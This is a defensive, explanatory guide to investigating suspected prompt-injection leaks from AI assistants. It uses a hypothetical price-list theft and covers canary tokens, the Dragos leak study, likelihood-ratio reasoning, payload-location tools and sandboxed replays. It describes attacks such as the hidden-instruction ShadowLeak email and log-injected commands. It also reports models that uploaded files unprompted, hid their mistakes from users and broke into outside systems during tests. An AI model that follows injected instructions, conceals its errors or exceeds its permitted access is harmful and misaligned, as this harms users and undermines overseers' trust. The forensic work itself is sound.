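Callbacks that carry data are more informative. If a request from Dana's assistant had contained three prices from the supplier list, only something that had read the list could have composed it. That would rule out a link scanner but not an intruder on the server.

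### Canary tokens and the Dragos study

Defenders can also plant canary tokens, which are unique addresses or credentials whose use shows that someone read the text containing them. In the largest published test on AI services, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts containing canary tokens between July and November 2026. Dragos published the results on 19 November. The study traced who could read the prompts, not prompt injection, so a stolen token in it doesn't mean that any model followed an attacker's instructions.

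According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each secret in a single request to a single provider. The secrets included web addresses, internet names, links to private repositories and credentials, including working AWS keys to accounts that Dragos controlled and that contained nothing of value. Because each secret existed nowhere else, its use identified the prompt that had contained it, when that prompt was sent and the route it had taken.

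Dragos found signs of compromise at at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of calls. They looked for stored files and more credentials, tried to activate language models in Amazon Bedrock, and created new users to keep their access. Cloud audit logs record actions of this kind.

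The design also let Moore work out where some of the copying happened. One provider had rejected some of the requests before any model ran, yet the attackers still had the keys from them. He concluded that someone was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. He also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to use of the secrets. The results implicated some resellers, which could log prompts with ordinary features, without breaking in.

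Most of the attention after publication went to OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hosting companies. It removed three of those companies and withdrew 125 model endpoints (addresses for calling a model) from its zero-data-retention category, some as a precaution. OpenRouter maintains that nobody breached its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, though Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. All three companies gave explanations:

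| Company | Explanation | Dates of affected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for one DeepSeek model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to the official service of MiniMax, the model's developer | 28 May to 11 November |

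Novita's case was a mistake rather than a break-in, so the three companies that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos considers compromised. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily after an incident involving a third party. Phala's dates fit Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, which places the theft of about 200 keys in the second half of October. This is weak evidence because several hosts had problems in the same months.

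Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory requested the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the figure was about two-thirds, which matters to anyone who was counting on a provider to have deleted the text. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) describes one case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after Moore had sent it, and several other devices opened it afterwards.

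If someone opens a web address from a prompt weeks later, the address must have been stored somewhere, whatever the customer's settings. A request within seconds is weaker evidence of storage, because software may fetch every link it receives. If the provider's systems automatically fetch addresses from prompts, an attacker whose payload contains one gets a callback even when the model ignored the payload. Use of a stolen AWS key is harder to explain as innocent, since someone has to take the key out of the text and try it.

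The study doesn't show how common such leaks are. Moore chose routes through resellers and smaller hosts as well as large providers, and, as Techno-Science notes, the results don't mean that every provider discloses conversations. If a stolen password had been in a prompt, prompt injection is only one possible explanation for the theft. The thief may instead have got the password from a company that handled the prompt.

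### Placing canary tokens before an incident

A company can use Moore's method on a small scale. Dana's company could have put a false supplier login in the price list. If someone tried the login, the company would know that a person or program had read the list and that the leak had happened before the attempt. It would not know whether the list had left through the assistant, through Dana or through a stolen laptop.

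If the price list, the assistant's system prompt and an old email each contain a different false login, the one the thief tries shows which text leaked. An application could also give the assistant a copy of the price list with one false login, while people who open the file normally see another. If the thief tried the login from the assistant's copy, that would point to the assistant, the provider or someone with access to their data, and make it unlikely that Dana had sent the ordinary file.

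Build systems can have canary tokens too. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from the security company Tracebit that places fake AWS credentials in GitHub workflows. If Cline's nightly job had contained one, and the attacker had collected it with the real credentials and tried it, it might have dated the theft to the hour. An unused canary token doesn't prove that nobody read the text around it, because attackers may take only what they want or recognise the trap.

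The token must also be something that the agent and ordinary software will not use. A web address is a poor choice in a mailbox where a filter opens every link. A credential works better, provided the agent has no reason to log in with it.

### When data leaves from the provider's servers

Network logs at the victim's company help only if the data crosses the company's network, which it often doesn't with a hosted assistant. The provider's servers read the mailbox through a connection the user authorised, run the model, and open web pages. If an injected instruction makes the assistant put private data into a web address and open it, the request goes from the provider's servers to the attacker's.

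In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The researchers sent a Gmail user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research their inbox, the agent read the hidden text, collected personal details from other emails and sent them to an address the researchers controlled. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so neither the user's computer nor the employer's firewall could detect it. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it before Radware published its findings in September.

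The fix blocked that attack, but an investigator on the customer's side still can't see the provider's outgoing requests. A clean proxy log is therefore almost no evidence against a leak from a hosted assistant, though it is good evidence when the assistant runs on the company's own machines.

Dana's price list would have appeared in the company's records because the assistant used the company's mail server. With the same payload, a hosted assistant that could open web pages could have sent the prices out in a web address. The company's records might then show only that the provider's service had read the mailbox and the file that morning. Proof that the prices had left would have to come from the provider's log of outgoing requests, from the attacker's server if the police seized it, or from a canary token.

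Canary tokens have an advantage here because they work no matter whose network the data crossed. According to Under30CEO, the three hosts in the Dragos study did not know about the thefts until Dragos told them. Their customers' firewalls could not have detected the copying because it happened on the hosts' own machines. Dragos found out because the thieves tried the keys. A company that wants the provider's log of outgoing requests should ask for it along with the prompts and responses, and include any suspicious address from the hostile email.

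## Deciding between injection and other explanations

Dana's company may be able to establish that its assistant sent the price list to an outside address at 09:14:10, but not why. Prompt injection is one explanation. Dana might also have asked for the message, the assistant might have made a mistake without any attacker, an intruder might have used her login, or someone might have been testing the assistant's security. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a central question in such cases is how the agent's actions differed from what its user requested, knew or intended, and this is hard to answer with current forensic methods.

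### Five explanations for one message

The explanations overlap unless investigators define them carefully, because every injection is also, in a sense, a model error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training and the system prompt), contextual factors (such as the content the agent reads) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). A successful injection can involve all three. For example, an application might fail to filter an email that contains a payload, and the model might then mistake the payload for an instruction.

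It is clearer to ask where the instruction to send the price list came from, but a plain log rarely contains the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Investigators therefore have to work out what other evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

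| Explanation | Evidence it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Something the assistant read before it opened the price list contains an instruction with that file and that address | The raw emails and the assistant's saved memory contain no such instruction, or the hostile email arrived after 09:14 |
| Dana's own request | Her prompt asks for the message, and she has dealings with the recipient | Her stored prompt asks only for a summary |
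| Model error without an attacker | The address belongs to a real contact, and an ordinary email contains a request the model could have misread | The address appears only in hidden text |
| Stolen login | A sign-in from an unfamiliar device, and a prompt that Dana doesn't recognise | The request came from her own laptop while she was using it |
| Authorised testing | A test plan that covers that morning, and a tester who owns the address | Everyone with permission to test denies it, and the address belongs to none of them |

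Most of the evidence in the right-hand column has exceptions. For example, malware on Dana's laptop could make an intruder's request look like hers, or she could have made a request in an earlier conversation that she has since deleted.

Investigators may be too quick to dismiss model error because sending a file to a stranger looks deliberate. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its models uploaded files to the internet without being told to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one case, described in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a user asked for a list of large lakes. The model found the answer with a short program, then put the file online so it could cite it. Session metadata from that case might look much like Dana's, with an ordinary request followed by an outgoing file.

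The assistant left the price list out of its summary, but this is also weaker evidence of an attacker than it seems, because a model may hide information without an attacker telling it to. OpenAI reported that several instances of a model in training had written instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

Smaller departures from a user's request are fairly common. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 394 steps from 100 agent sessions that contained no injection and found that the agent had departed from the user's request in 25 steps, about 6%.

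Authorised testing is hard to rule out because a test can reach people who never agreed to it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security evaluations. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this until extra monitoring revealed it, so until then either could have honestly denied testing anyone's live systems.

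A test by the UK's AI Security Institute came closer to prompt injection. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* describes how the institute's agent messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. If Dana's payload had come from a test like that, her company would have found the same traces as in a criminal attack, and could have told the two apart only by finding out who sent the email.

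### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if injection) / P(evidence if the other explanation)

A ratio well above 1 favours injection, a ratio well below 1 favours the other explanation, and a ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly matters. To update their view, investigators multiply:

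odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

Suppose Dana denies having sent the price list. She would almost certainly deny it if an injection caused the leak (say, 99% probability), and she would probably deny it if she had leaked the list on purpose (say, 90%). The ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so her denial is very weak evidence against a deliberate leak. It is stronger evidence against an innocent request, because she would have had little reason to hide one.

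A match between the address in the hidden text and the address that received the price list is much stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance of finding such a match after an injection, but only a 0.1% chance if an intruder used Dana's login for an unrelated theft. The match is then 900 times as likely after an injection. Investigators who had thought a stolen login ten times as likely as an injection should now think an injection 90 times as likely as a stolen login.

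The same match doesn't help separate a criminal's injection from an authorised test that used the same kind of payload. Both explanations predict the match equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The strength of a piece of evidence therefore depends on which explanations are being compared, and investigators should state in each finding which ones the evidence counts against.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would often be rough guesses. Writing them down is still useful because it makes investigators consider how likely the evidence would be if their explanation were wrong.

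### Rare attacks and false alarms

Like the traffic classifiers, even a good injection detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a flag catches 80% of attacks and fires on 1% of harmless sessions, and one session in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million sessions, the company would get these results:

| | Flag fires | Flag doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
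| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,079 flagged sessions, 80 contain an attack, so about 0.8% of the flags are correct. The flag's likelihood ratio of 80 is fairly high, but it only raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.8%. The same arithmetic applies when Microsoft's jailbreak flag is true.

A rate as low as one in 10,000 is realistic. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. Those incidents were not prompt injections, but a flag with the error rates above would have caught about five of them and raised about 1,400 false alarms.

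A second piece of evidence can change the result completely if it is independent, meaning that its chance of appearing in an attack, or in a harmless session, doesn't depend on whether the flag fired. Suppose the mail server recorded an attachment going to an address that nobody at the company had ever written to. If this happens in half of all attacks and in one harmless session in 2,000, its likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.0005 = 1,000. The two ratios multiply:

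odds of attack = (1/9,999) × 80 × 1,000 ≈ 8

Odds of 8 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 89%. The probability would have been only 9% based on the mail server's record alone, and 0.8% based on the flag alone.

The 89% applies only to the choice between an injection and a harmless session. It leaves out a thief with Dana's login, who could also have sent an attachment to a new address. The starting odds would also be wrong for a company that already knows its price list has leaked, because they describe sessions picked at random. That company needs to know how often such leaks come from injections rather than other causes.

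### Counting the same evidence twice

Security products copy one another's data. If Microsoft's detector flags an email, the flag may appear in the audit log, in a separate security database and in an alert to an administrator. In the example, an investigator who treated three copies of the flag as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 80 three times and put the probability of an attack at 98%. The correct figure is still 0.8%, because only one detector examined the email.

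Separate detectors can also make the same mistakes. Suppose the company adds one from another supplier, which also catches 80% of attacks and fires on 1% of harmless sessions. If the two were independent, a session that both flagged would have a 39% chance of containing an attack. But both might react to innocent phrases such as "forward this email to a colleague". The second detector's likelihood ratio has to take account of the first result:

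ratio = P(second flag if attack and first flag) / P(second flag if harmless and first flag)

If the second detector fires on 90% of the attacks the first one caught and on half of the first one's false alarms, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the probability of an attack rises from 0.8% to 1.4%.

Dana's company has the same problem with its evidence of the theft. The assistant's log of `send_mail`, the copy in Dana's sent folder and the mail server's entry all describe one message. They leave little doubt that the message went out, but they count as only one piece of evidence about why it did. Before multiplying the likelihood ratios for two records, investigators should check whether a single mistake or event could have produced both.

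### What the public record says about causes

Companies publish too little about past incidents for investigators to base their starting odds on them. Manifold Security has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full disclosure of the root cause, and only 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version. Fourteen cases are too few to show how often injection is the cause, and the companies that explain an incident fully may not be typical.

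Manifold has a commercial interest in these results. Manifold (2026) described its product in a funding announcement as showing security teams which tools agents call and what they do, so it benefits if customers think this information is missing. The percentages also depend on Manifold's judgement of what counts as full disclosure. The general finding is still plausible, since companies have obvious reasons not to publish details of their own failures.

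The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, too late for a customer to save a log with 30-day retention.

Better data may come from new reporting schemes. In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a framework that would require participants to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules in September, noting that the industry had no common standard. Until such schemes collect enough cases, a company's starting odds will depend mostly on its own history and circumstances. The odds of injection should start higher for an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can send files without confirmation than for one that only answers questions about internal documents.

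### Finding the payload in a surviving document

If candidate documents survive, software can help find the injected text in them. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this in a document that someone has already identified as contaminated. The method doesn't need access to the model the attacker targeted, so Dana's company could use it on the delivery notice even if it had since replaced its assistant.

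PromptLocate first splits each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings. It then searches the segments for instructions with a detector that prompts a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it. PromptLocate finds the shortest run of segments from the start of the document that triggers the detector, then marks the last segment in that run as injected and removes it. It repeats the search until the remaining text no longer triggers the detector.

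A payload can also contain material for the model to work on, such as a false sentence to repeat, which the detector tends to miss. PromptLocate therefore examines the text after each marked instruction, and checks whether a suspect passage makes the rest of the document less predictable to a small language model:

score = log P(rest of text, given the clean text before it) − log P(rest of text, given the clean text and the suspect passage)

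A positive score suggests that the passage doesn't belong there. PromptLocate marks the shortest passage with a positive score whose removal leaves text the detector accepts.

To test the method as a forensic tool, the researchers used Amazon reviews of 30 products. For each product, they combined seven genuine reviews with three fake ones, split a payload across the fake reviews, and asked a language model to summarise all ten. The payload was meant to make the model report poor quality. It succeeded for 30.0% of products with an attack assembled from standard tricks, and for 56.7% with NeuralExec, which optimises the payload automatically. The researchers then tried to identify the fake reviews, skipping the method's splitting step because each review was already a separate segment.

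| Method | Attack | Genuine reviews wrongly flagged | Fake reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector on each review | Standard tricks | 60% | 69% |
| Standard detector on each review | NeuralExec | 19% | 82% |
| PromptLocate | Standard tricks | 1% | 2% |
| PromptLocate | NeuralExec | 0% | 4% |

PromptLocate found nearly all the fake reviews, even though most of the standard attacks had failed. Finding a payload in Dana's email would therefore support the claim that an attacker planted one, but not that the assistant followed it. Because every product in the test had fake reviews, the results don't show how often the method would mark innocent text in a document with no payload. The test was also small, with 90 fake reviews per attack.

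Later methods work backwards from the harmful output. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) does this for assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its software repeatedly masks part of the retrieved text and reruns the model, narrowing the suspect passage to the shortest run of characters that accounts for the bad answer. This requires the logged prompt and a record of where each retrieved passage was in it.

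AgentTracer, which Yao and colleagues developed, starts from a suspicious tool call and the user request before it. A language model works out which actions the request allows, including unstated ones such as finding a file before sending it. It then uses the agent's saved reasoning to link each tool call to whatever led to it. AgentTracer follows the unauthorised calls back to their origin and reports an injection if that origin is outside content, such as an email. Otherwise, it treats the cause as a possible misunderstanding or execution error.

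In 94.17% of 600 logs of successful attacks, AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the payload entered. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it scored 94%, while seven other methods scored between 40% and 76%. Replacing the links taken from the agent's reasoning with the order of events lowered accuracy from 91% to 74%.

AgentTracer's rule is less useful for choosing between explanations than these figures suggest. Suppose Dana's assistant had misread a genuine supplier's request for "the current list" and sent the prices. The unauthorised call would still trace back to an outside email, so the rule would appear to classify an innocent mistake as an injection. The evaluation included only real attacks, so it didn't test this kind of case. Someone still has to read the email and judge whether its author was trying to instruct the assistant.

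None of these methods can work from session metadata alone, because they all need text. PromptLocate needs the contaminated document, *Needle-in-RAG* needs the prompt, and AgentTracer needs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results.

### Wording the findings

Investigators often have stronger evidence for some links of an attack than for others, and a report that uses "confirmed" or "likely" loosely can hide the difference. Four fixed phrases are enough for most findings:

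- **Recorded**: a system logged the event or preserved the item itself, and the only realistic doubt is whether that record is accurate.
- **Strongly supported**: no record shows it directly, but independent evidence fits it much better than any other explanation.
- **Consistent with**: the evidence fits it, but fits at least one other explanation about as well.
- **Not determinable**: the evidence that could decide the matter no longer exists, or never did.

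Suppose Dana's company has the session metadata, the mail server's log and her chat history. The table shows how each of the five links rates on the scale if the hostile email survives and if it doesn't.

| Link | If the email survives | If the email is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Recorded: the raw message contains the white text, and its headers date its arrival | Not determinable |
| Retrieval | Recorded: the log of `read_mail` includes the message's identifier | Recorded that the assistant read a message; not determinable whether it contained a payload |
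| Entry | Strongly supported: the token counts fit only if the white text is included, and the price list went to an address found only there | Not determinable |
| Following | Strongly supported: the file and address match the payload, and Dana asked only for a summary | Consistent with injection, and with a model error |
| Effect | Recorded by the mail server | Recorded by the mail server |

The claim that a prompt injection caused the leak depends on all five links, so it can be no better supported than the weakest one. With the email, the company could call the claim strongly supported, and a successful replay would add evidence that the assistant followed the payload. The company could say only that the leak is consistent with an injection if it didn't have the email. In the Cline case, the payload is recorded in issue #8904, but the published evidence is only consistent with the claim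 that the payload led to the theft.

A finding of "not determinable" should include the reason, such as "the company deleted the logs on 3 March" or "the application never recorded tool results". Companies often write "we found no evidence of prompt injection" instead. A company could truthfully write that after reading every transcript or without having any to read, so a customer deciding whether to change a password can't tell which happened.

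## Replaying the suspected attack in a rebuilt copy

Even with the hostile email, Dana's company can only infer that the assistant followed it. The company can test that inference with a replay, which means running the suspected attack in a rebuilt copy of the system. If the copy reads the email and then sends out the price list, the email could have caused the theft. How much more the company can conclude depends on how closely the copy matches the original and on what the copy does without the email.

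### Restoring the assistant's state

The copy has to give the model the same context and tools it had on the morning of the incident. Investigators rarely recover all of this, but they can bound the effect of a missing piece by running the replay with each plausible version of it. For example, if the copy sends the price list about equally often with the system prompt from before the incident as with the one from after it, it hardly matters which was in use.

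| What to restore | Where to get it | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model name in the session metadata | Try every version that could have run under that name |
| System prompt | Configuration backups or the code repository | Try the nearest earlier and later versions |
| Tool definitions and permissions | The application's code, in the version installed at the time | Run with and without the doubtful tools |
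| Memory | Saved memory files, with later changes undone | Run with the surviving memory and with none |
| Retrieval index | A backup, or a new index of documents that existed at the time | Give the document to the model directly |
| Suspected document | The raw original, processed as the application did | A reconstruction tests only the reconstructed text |
| Sampling settings | The trace or the application's code | Try the provider's defaults and a few other values |

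The system prompt needs the most care because one sentence in it can decide the result. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs and had models investigate the faults the logs described. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the hidden command in 53.8% of trials, but in only 1.9% when the system prompt told it to report its findings without carrying out fixes. The effect of a prompt can also be hard to predict. Llama 3.3 70B carried out the remote code execution attacks in 29 of 30 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in 19 of 30 when the prompt urged it to apply fixes directly.

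Tools can be harder to restore than the prompt. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw doesn't explicitly log which capabilities an agent had. It sometimes saves the names of the tools and the lengths of their descriptions, but not the descriptions. In their tests, the runtime logs also listed the tools offered to the model. Those entries don't identify the session, but they usually appear just after a run starts, so investigators can often match them to a session by time.

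Memory saved after the incident may include notes the model wrote because of the attack. If investigators load those notes into the copy, the payload may enter the context window twice, so they should restore the memory as it was before the session.

If nobody can rebuild the retrieval index, investigators can supply the document as a simulated tool result. The replay then tests whether the model follows the payload, but not whether the assistant would have retrieved the document. The copy also has to extract text the same way the original did. If it strips out white text and the original didn't, the replay of Dana's email will fail because the payload never reaches the model.

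Investigators can check the finished copy against the token counts in the session metadata. The first model call in Dana's session had 2,140 input tokens. If the copy's first call, made with her request from the chat history, also has 2,140, its system prompt, tool descriptions and request have the right total length. A different count means something in the copy still differs from the original.

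### When the model has changed or gone

The replay may run on a different version of the model even if the model name matches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version behind an existing name without announcing it. OpenAI's service provides a `system_fingerprint` field to help customers track such changes. If the application logged that field, investigators can compare it with the value from the replay. A different value suggests that the provider has changed something, but it doesn't show whether the change affects the attack.

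Without a fingerprint, investigators can run some ordinary sessions from the same week through the copy, if their text survives. If the copy often chooses different tools from the original on these harmless requests, its behaviour on the hostile email is poor evidence of what the original did.

Providers also withdraw models. Cline's triage workflow used `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire that model on 22 January 2027, after which requests to it would fail. These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates, so investigators should check whether a partner still offers the model. OpenAI's standard API also stops accepting requests for a model after its shutdown date. Investigators who expect to need a replay should run it early, even if they haven't finished collecting other evidence.

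Once the original model is gone, a replay on its replacement mainly tests the replacement. Even models from the same company can respond very differently: Claude Opus 4.6 ran the hidden command in 8.8% of Shah's trials with the ordinary prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A replacement that follows the payload is some evidence that the old model could have done so, but one that ignores it is very weak evidence about the old model, since the provider may have trained the new one to resist such attacks.

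A company that uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can avoid this problem by keeping a copy. It should also record how it ran the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) attributes differences in performance between providers of the same open-weight model partly to the templates that format prompts and to quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

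### Why identical inputs can lead to different actions

Even in a perfect copy, the theft may not recur on the first run. Gruber and Hilgert's OpenClaw agent varied between runs even when they held fixed every variable they controlled. They attribute the variation to sampling, context assembly and external state.

Sampling is the random choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

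P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four possible tokens, where the most likely one has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. A replay at the wrong temperature can therefore give the wrong success rate for the attack.

In an agent, one token can determine the action. Suppose that after reading Dana's mail, the model has a 35% chance of starting a call to `read_file` and a 65% chance of starting its summary. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so this one choice can determine whether a theft occurs.

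The context supplied to the model changes as the agent's files and memory change. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically. The choice depended on the context supplied with the request. An investigator who looked only for a scheduled job could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

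External state, such as the clock, web pages and replies from other services, may have changed since the attack and could change the replay's result. Investigators can reduce this variation by setting the copy's clock to the time of the incident and having its tools return recorded or prepared responses.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable token, but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending a Qwen3 model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

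The cause was rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A server may choose the order based on how many requests it is processing together, so other customers' traffic can affect an answer. When the researchers used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

That software is slower, and few providers would want to use it for everyone. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose output fell by 56% when one request in a batch had to be exactly repeatable. The lost speed matters much less for a replay. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models, that investigators can use if they run the model themselves.

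Prompt caching is another source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured its effect on 80 multi-step agent tasks, with requests sent one at a time at temperature zero. Repeated runs all matched exactly when cached prompts were not reused, but reuse changed the agent's course in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and how it was served. The cache's contents depend on earlier requests, so even a complete copy of one request may not reproduce its answer.

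Investigators can turn off prompt caching for the replay, but they should check the reported cached-token counts. In the same study, one server's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache intact.

Exact repeatability helps investigators identify which change to the copy altered its behaviour, but it doesn't help them estimate how often the payload works, because twenty identical runs amount to one trial. For that estimate, they should keep the original temperature and let the random choices differ between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation in serving has the largest effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A payload that works only some of the time may well depend on tokens in that range.

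### Running the replay safely

The payload is still dangerous, so the copy should have no access to real mail, files or credentials. Dana's company could give the copy an invented price list of the same length and format as the real one. It should be able to reach the model's provider but nothing else on the internet. A substitute for `send_mail` can record each request and return the usual confirmation without sending anything.

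If the substitute returns an unusual message, the model may react to that message instead of the payload. Shah intercepted every command and ended each trial at the first dangerous one, because the interception would have affected the model's later steps. Dana's company can stop a replay at the first call to `send_mail` for the same reason.

Investigators should define success before the first run. In Dana's case, success could mean that the copy tries to send the price list to the address in the white text. A looser definition can change the result a lot. In Shah's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the hidden command word for word, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials.

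Each trial should start from the same saved state. Otherwise, something the assistant saves to memory in one trial could affect the next.

Two sets of control trials help isolate the payload's effect. In the first, investigators remove the hostile email and change nothing else. If the copy still sends files, the cause lies elsewhere. In the second, they keep the email's visible delivery notice but replace the instructions in white text with harmless text of similar length. If the copy still sends files, the visible notice may be triggering the transfer.

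Without the email, the copy does not have the outside address, so it would almost never meet the strict definition of success. Investigators should therefore also count how often it opens the price list or sends any file to anyone.

These controls are necessary because some models take dangerous actions without an attacker. Shah included ten log entries that described realistic errors but contained no injection. With the ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 44% of those trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. An investigator who tested only the suspected document could have blamed it for commands the model would have issued anyway.

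Suppose Dana's copy sends the price list to the outside address in 7 of 20 trials with the email, and sends no file to anyone in 20 trials without it. If the email made no difference, the chance that all seven cases would fall among the trials with the email would be about 1 in 240. If the copy also sends no files in the 20 trials without the white text, the instructions are the likely cause.

### Putting an interval around the success rate

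Seven successes in 20 trials give a success rate of 35%, but another 20 trials could easily produce four or ten, so the report should include a confidence interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because it is calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of successes, without an approximation that may fail in small samples.

For a 95% interval, the lower limit p_L is the success rate at which seven or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit p_U is the rate at which seven or fewer would have that probability:

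Σ (k = 7 to 20) C(20, k) p_L^k (1 − p_L)^(20 − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to 7) C(20, k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(20 − k) = 0.025

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 trials succeed. Solving the equations gives an interval from about 15% to 59%. With 70 successes in 200 trials, it would narrow to about 28% to 42%. The interval accounts only for chance, so running more trials won't correct for errors in the copy, such as a wrong system prompt.

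Shah's study is a useful example of repeated testing with these intervals. It covered eight models and three system prompts. For each combination of model and system prompt, it ran 32 attack payloads five times each at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 160 attack trials. The table gives the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the hidden one.

| Model | Ordinary prompt (95% interval) | Prompt that forbids fixes (95% interval) |
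|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9–91.2%) | 30.0% (23.0–37.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7–61.7%) | 1.9% (0.4–5.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5–60.4%) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9–14.2%) | 0.6% (0.0–3.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% (0.0–2.3%) | 0.0% (0.0–2.3%) |

These figures are averages over very different payloads. GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload in all five trials and followed another, disguised as a routine repair procedure, in all five, so its average of 52.5% is a poor guide to either. Even when a payload succeeds in five out of five trials, the interval for its success rate runs from about 48% to 100%. An investigation usually concerns one document, so it is better to test that document many times than to rely on a benchmark average.

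### What the replay can establish

A successful replay shows that the document could have caused the action, not that it did. Dana's email would still work in the copy even if she had sent the price list herself that morning, or if the original assistant had never opened the email. The company needs separate evidence that the payload was in the original assistant's context window.

Successful trials support the suspected attack more strongly if the copy usually makes the same tool calls in the same order as the logged session, with similar output token counts. However, a request from Dana could also fit the log.

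A low success rate doesn't rule out an injection, because attackers can try many times. If a payload works 2% of the time and 100 assistants each read it once, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, assuming the trials are independent.

A failed replay counts against an injection only as far as the copy is faithful and the trials are many. Let f be the probability that the copy is faithful and s the payload's success rate in a faithful copy. If an unfaithful copy never reproduces the attack, then:

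P(no success in n trials, if injection caused the leak) = f(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − f)

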